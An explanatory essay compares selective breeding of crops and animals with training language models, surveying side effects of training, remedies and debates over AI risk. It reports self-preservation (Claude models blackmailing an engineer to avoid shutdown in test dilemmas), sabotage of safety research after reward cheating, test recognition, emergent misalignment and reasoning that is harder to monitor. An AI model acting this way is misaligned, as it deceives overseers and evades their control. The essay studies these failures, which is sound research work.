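This limit contributes to what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect, which can arise when developers use direct preference optimization to make rejected replies less likely. Suppose a model calculates a score for each of three replies, converts the scores to probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and a developer trains against the third reply. Lowering that reply's probability by gradient descent raises the other two scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely reply gains most.

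| Reply | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.81 |
| Second | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.18 |
| Third (trained against) | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 |

This calculation uses a step size of 1 and adjusts the scores directly. The second reply became less likely although nobody trained against it. Ren and Sutherland use the effect to explain why training this way for too long can make even the preferred replies less likely.

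Relaxed selection partly resembles forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill while learning something new, but weights do not mutate as genes do. Forgetting occurs when new training moves weights that the old skill depends on and no old examples move them back. If the kernel between the new examples and the old skill were always zero, the skill would survive any amount of ordinary training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* uses the kernel to study forgetting, and connects the better retention of old knowledge under reinforcement learning to the training data.

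Weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent, is a closer match to relaxed selection. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight that the current examples do not reinforce gradually moves toward zero. If each step removed one part in 100,000 of such a weight, about 37 per cent would remain after 100,000 steps.

Deliberate removal depends on people's choices, so it can happen in training as easily as in breeding. A developer might train a model to stop giving harsh criticism and find that it also points out fewer serious mistakes. Like breeders who removed bitter compounds from crops, the developer would know about the change but might not know that the trait had a second use.

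### Other differences between the two processes

Breeders choose among plants that already differ, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to move every weight, so it doesn't need a population or a lucky mutation. It also doesn't run out of variation to work with, as selection can, although its steps shrink as the model's predictions approach their targets.

Reinforcement learning is more like breeding because it depends on variation among the model's own attempts. Developers select directly when they compare several versions of a model and release the best one. If versions that score higher on one trait tend to do worse on another, choosing the highest scorer will lower the second trait on average. The developer also accepts the chosen version's unmeasured traits, as a breeder does when keeping a plant.

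Developers can save exact copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, whereas a seed bank that stores too few plants may miss a rare allele. Developers can also run a newly invented test on both the old and new versions of the model. However, restoring the old version would undo everything the model had gained since. To combine an old trait with new abilities, developers would usually need to train the model again.

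Training is also much faster. The Illinois breeders needed more than a century for 116 rounds of selection, while a training run can make thousands of steps in a day. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* similarly compares evolution with learning in the brain. At two updates per second, a brain would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year human generation. These counts do not measure how much each process achieves, because an update is not equivalent to a generation. Developers can repeat many tests within hours, while a breeder may have to wait for next season, but side effects can still build up quickly between tests during training.

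Unlike a crop, a language model can also represent its trainers' aims. It can describe what a helpful answer should look like, and developers can use this in training. The same ability could make tests less reliable if a model recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 5 often seems to, and behaves differently in it. Crop trials don't have this problem, though a potato's toxin level may depend on the soil in the trial.

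### The dispute over evolution and breeding

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI training to natural selection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, gives the example of squirrels. Understanding winter and planning for it would require a sophisticated brain, so squirrels evolved an instinct to hoard nuts instead. Similarly, a liking for sweetness helped our ancestors find nutritious food, but now leads people to eat food that harms them.

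Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent also favours whatever mechanism most easily improves the measured behaviour. They suggest that models learned to flatter people because the training data did not clearly separate helping someone from winning that person's approval. They expect a superintelligent AI to acquire aims that its developers neither wanted nor predicted, and to cause human extinction as a side effect.

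In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already called natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, because developers can deliberately shape training. He preferred the comparison with animal breeding. He thought humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits, at least within the present range of human behaviour. He suggested that with careful breeders, the process might not fail until far beyond current human abilities.

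*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses this view to argue for optimism. Breeders choose animals' living conditions, just as developers choose a model's training text and rewards. Dogs have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The essay argues that gradient descent should do better still, because it adjusts weights directly and can teach a model complex human concepts. But it acknowledges that understanding a value does not guarantee acting on it, and that a superintelligent dog might not create a world that people want.

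A commenter on Yudkowsky and Soares's book made nearly the opposite argument. Tigers evolved to be hard for their prey to see, and many of those animals cannot distinguish orange from green. The tiger's colour could therefore become conspicuous to humans without making it a worse hunter. The commenter expects AI systems to change in similar ways in traits that nobody monitors. Breeders start with a familiar animal, whereas developers do not know which traits a new model may have. Even so, breeding pugs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems.

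Another participant objected that this makes training sound too arbitrary. Many functions can fit the same training data, but neural networks tend to learn the simpler ones. It is harder to tell whether the simplest function that fits the data is the one developers want. The commenter replied that the tendency towards simplicity is real but does not solve the problem, because developers do not know how to choose the right data.

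Jeremy Gillen defends the book's comparison with evolution by reading it as showing only that training affects an AI's preferences in complicated ways people do not yet understand. The book's stronger conclusion also requires that some complications be hard to find or fix, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on its aims or built other AIs. Gillen therefore thinks listing differences between evolution and AI development misses much of the argument. One critic responded that few readers would understand the book so narrowly.

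Another defender of the evolution analogy said that the comparison with breeding leaves out a change of circumstances. Human desires suited a world with few options reasonably well, but technology then gave people many new ways to satisfy them. A powerful AI might also gain options that no safe test could reproduce.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, one speaker raises a more practical objection, that developers routinely train systems for very specific tasks and get systems that perform them. This is good evidence that training can produce a behaviour that developers measure, but weaker evidence about untested behaviours, which worried the commenter who gave the tiger example.

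### What crops add to the example of dogs

The hopeful essay relies on dogs, whose owners can see every day whether the animal is friendly. Dogs are therefore good evidence that breeding can shape a trait people care about and keep observing. Some crops support this too, such as hard red spring wheat, in which breeders kept protein high because bakers paid for it. Dogs are less informative about traits that nobody observes, and crops provide many more cases involving those traits, including the tomato colour mutation's effect on sugar.

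A lack of monitoring lets a harmful change continue, but unmonitored traits don't always get worse, as the tougher leaves of durum wheat show. The direction of a side effect depends on how the traits are connected, which G and K describe.

Celery may be an example of the unreliable proxies that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because breeders who choose undamaged plants could unknowingly select for irritant psoralens.

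Crop breeding does involve some changes in circumstances similar to the one critics say it leaves out. For example, a fungus arrived that attacked maize with Texas cytoplasm. Tests in the Philippines had already suggested that this maize was vulnerable. An AI developer can likewise test a model in unfamiliar settings, but may have no comparable way to test what the model would do with much greater power.

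## Measured side effects of training language models

Researchers can use the formulas for gradient descent to explain how side effects can arise, but they have to measure how large those effects are in a working model. They do this much as the Illinois breeders did with maize, by changing one trait in a chosen direction and testing others they did not target.

### Warmth and accuracy

Developers often train chatbots to sound friendly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests whether this makes them less accurate. The researchers collected 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, and one model each from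 Mistral and Alibaba.

The researchers compared each warmth-trained model with its original version on four sets of questions. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, and warmth training raised the average error rate on every set.

| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
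| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. They had become more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users regardless of whether the users were right. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but most of these averages are lower.

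Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of what the examples contain, so Ibrahim and her co-authors also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. The response was lopsided, as it was for oil in the Illinois protein strains.

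Warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877. Longer replies tended to be more accurate, but adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only slightly, to 7.0 points.

The link between warmth and error seems to exist before any further training. When the researchers instructed three of the original models to be warm, without changing their weights, accuracy often fell too, though less consistently. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting others, and that models learn the two habits together. If so, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement might teach models to be warm without avoiding contradiction, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

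The experiment has two main weaknesses. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals, so some of the training examples may have become less accurate when they were made warmer. They also used a fairly simple form of fine-tuning, and commercial developers may have better ways to keep a warm model accurate.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

A side effect can also reach well beyond the subject of the training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the reply did not mention. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. It also told users that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice.

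The researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. To measure it, they asked models eight open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

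Three comparison groups of models did not become broadly misaligned: those trained on secure code, those trained to comply with harmful requests, and those trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the effect depends on the intent that the examples imply, as well as on the code itself. Crops have no equivalent, because an allele has the same effects whatever the breeder's reasons for selecting it.

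The misalignment also depended on the format of the questions and answers. Betley and colleagues trained models on number sequences generated by a model they had instructed to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666. The trained models gave the most misaligned answers when the questions followed the format of the training examples. Models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in the form of code.

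Stopping training early did not look promising as a remedy. In one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the difference in misalignment between training on secure and insecure code appeared after about 40 steps. The model was still getting better at its coding task, so stopping there would have limited that improvement.

Other groups have produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent. Most of these experiments used examples that were at least partly machine-written. When one group used incorrect text written by people, the model became broadly misaligned but was often incoherent.

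Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, described a more realistic case in a 2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model in a setting where it learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they gave it real work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project. Evans also described training a model on 90 facts about one person's tastes, such as a favourite composer. Someone checking each fact separately would have found it harmless, but all of them fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to answer as Hitler, including on political questions that the training had not covered.

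### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented side effect in a product came from an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

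A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, flattery loses:

(0.8 × −0.3) + (0.2 × 0.5) = −0.14

If they make up 40 per cent, it wins slightly:

(0.6 × −0.3) + (0.4 × 0.5) = +0.02

The main reward still penalises flattery in the second case, but training now favours it. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

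Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But their approval was poor evidence that the update was safe, because the new reward had also trained the model to win approval. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests they used to decide whether to release a model measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

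OpenAI recognised GPT‑4o's sycophancy within three days of starting the release. Because it had kept the old weights, it was able to restore the previous version in about 24 hours. The toxin in the Lenape potato, by comparison, took two years to discover. However, the model had far more users than Lenape ever had. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Flattery is also easy to notice in conversation, whereas a small fall in accuracy would probably have taken longer to find.

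OpenAI's account of the causes is an early assessment, and the company did not publish experiments that isolate the effect of each change. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a side effect can get past a developer's tests, but weaker evidence that user ratings caused this one.

### General skills, calibration and variety

Fine-tuning can also weaken skills that nobody was training. In the warmth experiment, four of the five models scored about the same as before on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, but the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 percentage points. Mathematics scores and refusals of harmful requests hardly changed in any of the five. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed the loss of accuracy in four of the models.

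A more extreme loss occurred when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on code. The model then answered every question with code, including questions about what it would do with power over the world. This happened whether the training code was secure or insecure.

Training can also change a model's confidence. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers an 80 per cent probability of being right, about 80 per cent of them are right. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after the later stages of training.

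Replies can become less varied when training makes an already likely reply even more likely. In the earlier example of the squeezing effect, the chance that two attempts would produce different replies fell from about 45 per cent to 32 per cent, although the developer meant only to discourage the third reply.

### When training does not spread

Developers often have the opposite problem, in which a good behaviour fails to carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct its Claude models' behaviour in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model controls a company's email, learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and can blackmail him to prevent it. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22 per cent of runs, averaged over three such dilemmas.

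The researchers first trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI did not take the harmful option, but this helped only a little. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better. So did a far smaller set in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
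| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Per token (a word or piece of a word), the advice examples were about 28 times as efficient as the largest test-like set, even though they resembled the test less. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent.

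Training on test-like dilemmas also failed to reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits, where the model trained on advice did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. The two models differ in other respects, so this comparison is only supporting evidence.

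In another experiment, training on text about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though few of these texts resembled the test. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution training also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original problem mainly to training that had not generalised far enough. Most of the earlier safety examples were ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour depended on the name.

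These successes are not typical. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of examples to find the ones that worked, and they acknowledge that they do not fully understand why those sets worked.

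Evans expects that training on narrow good behaviour can also make a model more ethical in general. But he thinks developers need good behaviour to take a specific form and be extremely reliable, while almost any kind of broad misbehaviour is bad. If a model with a billion users gave one in 1,000 of them a seriously misaligned response, it would affect a million people.

### Does the breeding comparison predict the spread?

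Without measured covariances to put into Lande's equation, the comparison with breeding does not predict that training a model on insecure code will affect its politics, or that training it to refuse one kind of blackmail will have so little effect elsewhere.

Similarity between examples does not reliably predict how training will carry over, either. In Betley's experiments, misalignment was strongest on questions that resembled the training examples. But in Kutasov's experiments, the training examples least like the test worked as well as a far larger set that closely matched it, and their effects carried over better to the audits.

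Breeding helps explain why two kinds of training can give similar scores on one test but different results elsewhere. In the Illinois maize, oil content rose mainly because the germs grew larger and fell mainly because they became less oily. Reaching the same oil content in a different way could have affected the rest of the kernel differently. Similarly, two sets of training examples may change different parts of a model and still produce the same test score.

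Evans offers an explanation that has no counterpart in plants. During pretraining, a model learns from text about many kinds of people. Few people in that text secretly write harmful code but are kind and honest in everything else, so fine-tuning on insecure code may make the model imitate a generally malicious person. This would explain why the effect disappears when the user has asked for the insecure code. Evans adds that researchers do not have a full explanation.

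Side effects may be partly predictable before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, for each test question before fine-tuning it on a narrow task. These activations partly predicted how well aligned its answers to the different questions would be afterwards. The researchers also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example.

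In reinforcement learning, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Breeders do something similar when they estimate how strongly they are selecting on each trait. Neither line of research yet lets a developer look up how much one kind of training will change an unrelated behaviour.

### Different models, same mistakes

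Side effects matter more if many models share them, just as a hidden flaw did more damage in 1970 because most American maize had the same cytoplasm. Users who want a reliable answer sometimes ask several models and take the majority answer. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right on about 99.6 per cent of questions.

Real models fall far short of this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority often chose a different answer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

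*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public leaderboards and found that different models often gave the same wrong answer. This was more common between models that shared characteristics and between more accurate models. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has said that the models are related. The number of models can therefore overstate their diversity, as the number of maize hybrids did in 1970.

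An older result suggests how unlikely this agreement would be by chance. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested got the same 160 questions wrong on a test of more than 12,000. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had guessed, about 23 per cent of them should have chosen the most popular wrong answer. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did.

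Some of the agreement may come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. That could also help explain why more accurate models agree more. It seems a weaker explanation for the Colombian result, where the best model answered nine-tenths of the questions correctly while the majority did worse.

None of these comparisons shows that fine-tuning causes the shared errors. Models also learn from overlapping pretraining text, and some are built directly from others. Whatever the cause, users face the same risk that a second model may repeat the first one's mistake.

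### Balancing several goals

Rewarding several behaviours at once is the training counterpart of a selection index. OpenAI was already doing this when GPT-4o became sycophantic, so the method's success depends on choosing suitable weights and including the behaviours that matter.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to design training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent worked on one problem, tried to improve several safety scores together, and had to keep the trained model's general ability largely intact. This resembles a breeder's use of a restricted index to improve disease resistance while holding yield roughly steady.

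The best methods reduced all ten problems. The improvements carried over to a test that the agents had not trained on, to longer audit conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Each training attempt took only about 30 minutes on one processor.

The agents worked on problems that researchers already had good tests for, whereas many crop losses involved traits that nobody was measuring. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the audits only approximate misbehaviour in real use, and nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

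### Changing the training examples

Developers can also mix good examples with bad ones, or train on good examples afterwards. According to Betley and colleagues, one group found that insecure code had to make up at least 75 per cent of the examples to cause emergent misalignment. Later training on a small number of good examples reduced the misalignment considerably, even when they came from an unrelated field.

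But ordinary tests can make this remedy look more successful than it is. Evans told Qureshi about a model trained on recipes that were mostly normal, except that those containing fish or seafood included a harmful ingredient. When asked how to make money quickly, the model sensibly suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Evans's team also found that after later corrective training, misalignment could still reappear in contexts resembling the original bad examples.

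Backcrossing can leave unwanted wild alleles next to the selected gene. Similarly, training on good examples may remove bad behaviour almost everywhere except near the subject of the bad examples. A breeder knows where on the chromosome to look for leftover alleles, but a developer who does not know which examples caused the problem does not know which subjects to check.

Even removing bad examples, instead of just diluting them, can fail to prevent misalignment. Developers often train a new model, the student, on text from an existing one, the teacher. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate number sequences. They removed any sequence containing a number with negative associations, such as 666 or 911, but training a student on the rest could still make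 it misaligned. Evans says such transfer is strongest when the teacher and student come from the same base model.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied what they call "hereditary traits" in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a fictional scenario. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the training examples did not remove these two traits, but replacing the teacher model's answers with another model's did. A third trait, negative emotion, depended less on the teacher.

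For a breeder, the equivalent is choosing a different parent instead of discarding the worst offspring. The parent passes on traits the breeder was not looking for, and removing only the plants that show them may leave the causes in the remaining plants.

### Inoculation prompting and persona vectors

Inoculation prompting works by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on insecure code while instructing them to be malicious and evil. When they removed this instruction for testing, the models rarely misbehaved, presumably because the instruction already explained the bad code, so training changed the models' usual character less.

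The nearest counterpart in breeding is deliberately relaxed selection. If a breeder gives every plot plenty of nitrogen, plants gain little from alleles that help them acquire it, so selection for yield will favour those alleles less.

A second paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tried this with two harmless traits. The training examples rewarded replies that were both playful and brief, but the researchers wanted only the playfulness. By asking for brevity during training, they kept almost all the playfulness and avoided almost all the brevity. In other cases the method overshot and pushed the model away from the unwanted trait.

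Inoculation still leaves the unwanted behaviour easy to bring out. The inoculated models misbehaved when told "You are evil", and to some degree when told that they write insecure code. Even telling them that they write secure code had this effect. A company that deployed such a model as a programming assistant might therefore trigger the problem with an ordinary instruction.

Kutasov and colleagues used similar reasoning to strengthen good behaviour. They found that training a model on well-behaved replies to instructions to be ruthless reduced harmful choices more than training without those instructions, because the training had to overcome the instructions.

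A persona vector is the difference between a model's activations on examples with a trait, such as sycophancy, and its activations on examples without it. Researchers can monitor this pattern or adjust its strength during training or use. According to Betley and colleagues, suppressing such patterns can substantially reduce emergent misalignment.

A persona vector is somewhat like a DNA marker, which lets a breeder select a trait without growing the plant to maturity. In both cases, someone has to choose which trait to look for. Evans cautions that a vector gives researchers some control over a behaviour but does not explain everything the model has learned about a concept such as evil.

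### Broader tests before release

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and said problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the evidence came only from testers' impressions. It also planned an extra trial phase with volunteers. These steps resemble the glycoalkaloid checks that potato breeders adopted after Lenape, except that OpenAI also gave weight to concerns it could not yet measure.

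Ibrahim's results suggest an easy way to improve tests: add a sentence expressing sadness or a mistaken opinion to existing questions. These altered questions exposed more errors than the plain ones did. But a short list of added sentences would not have revealed the model that misbehaved only when someone mentioned the sea, just as American yield trials could not reveal the weakness of Texas cytoplasm.

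A test also becomes less informative when developers train on cases like it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate poorly predicted its behaviour elsewhere, so Kutasov and colleagues now prefer to judge a remedy on tests that differ from the remedy's training examples. Developers who keep such tests separate cannot use them to correct the model directly.

Testers have often relied on models' written reasoning to find problems they would miss by reading only the answers. Lindsey reports that this method is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore putting more effort into monitoring activations directly.
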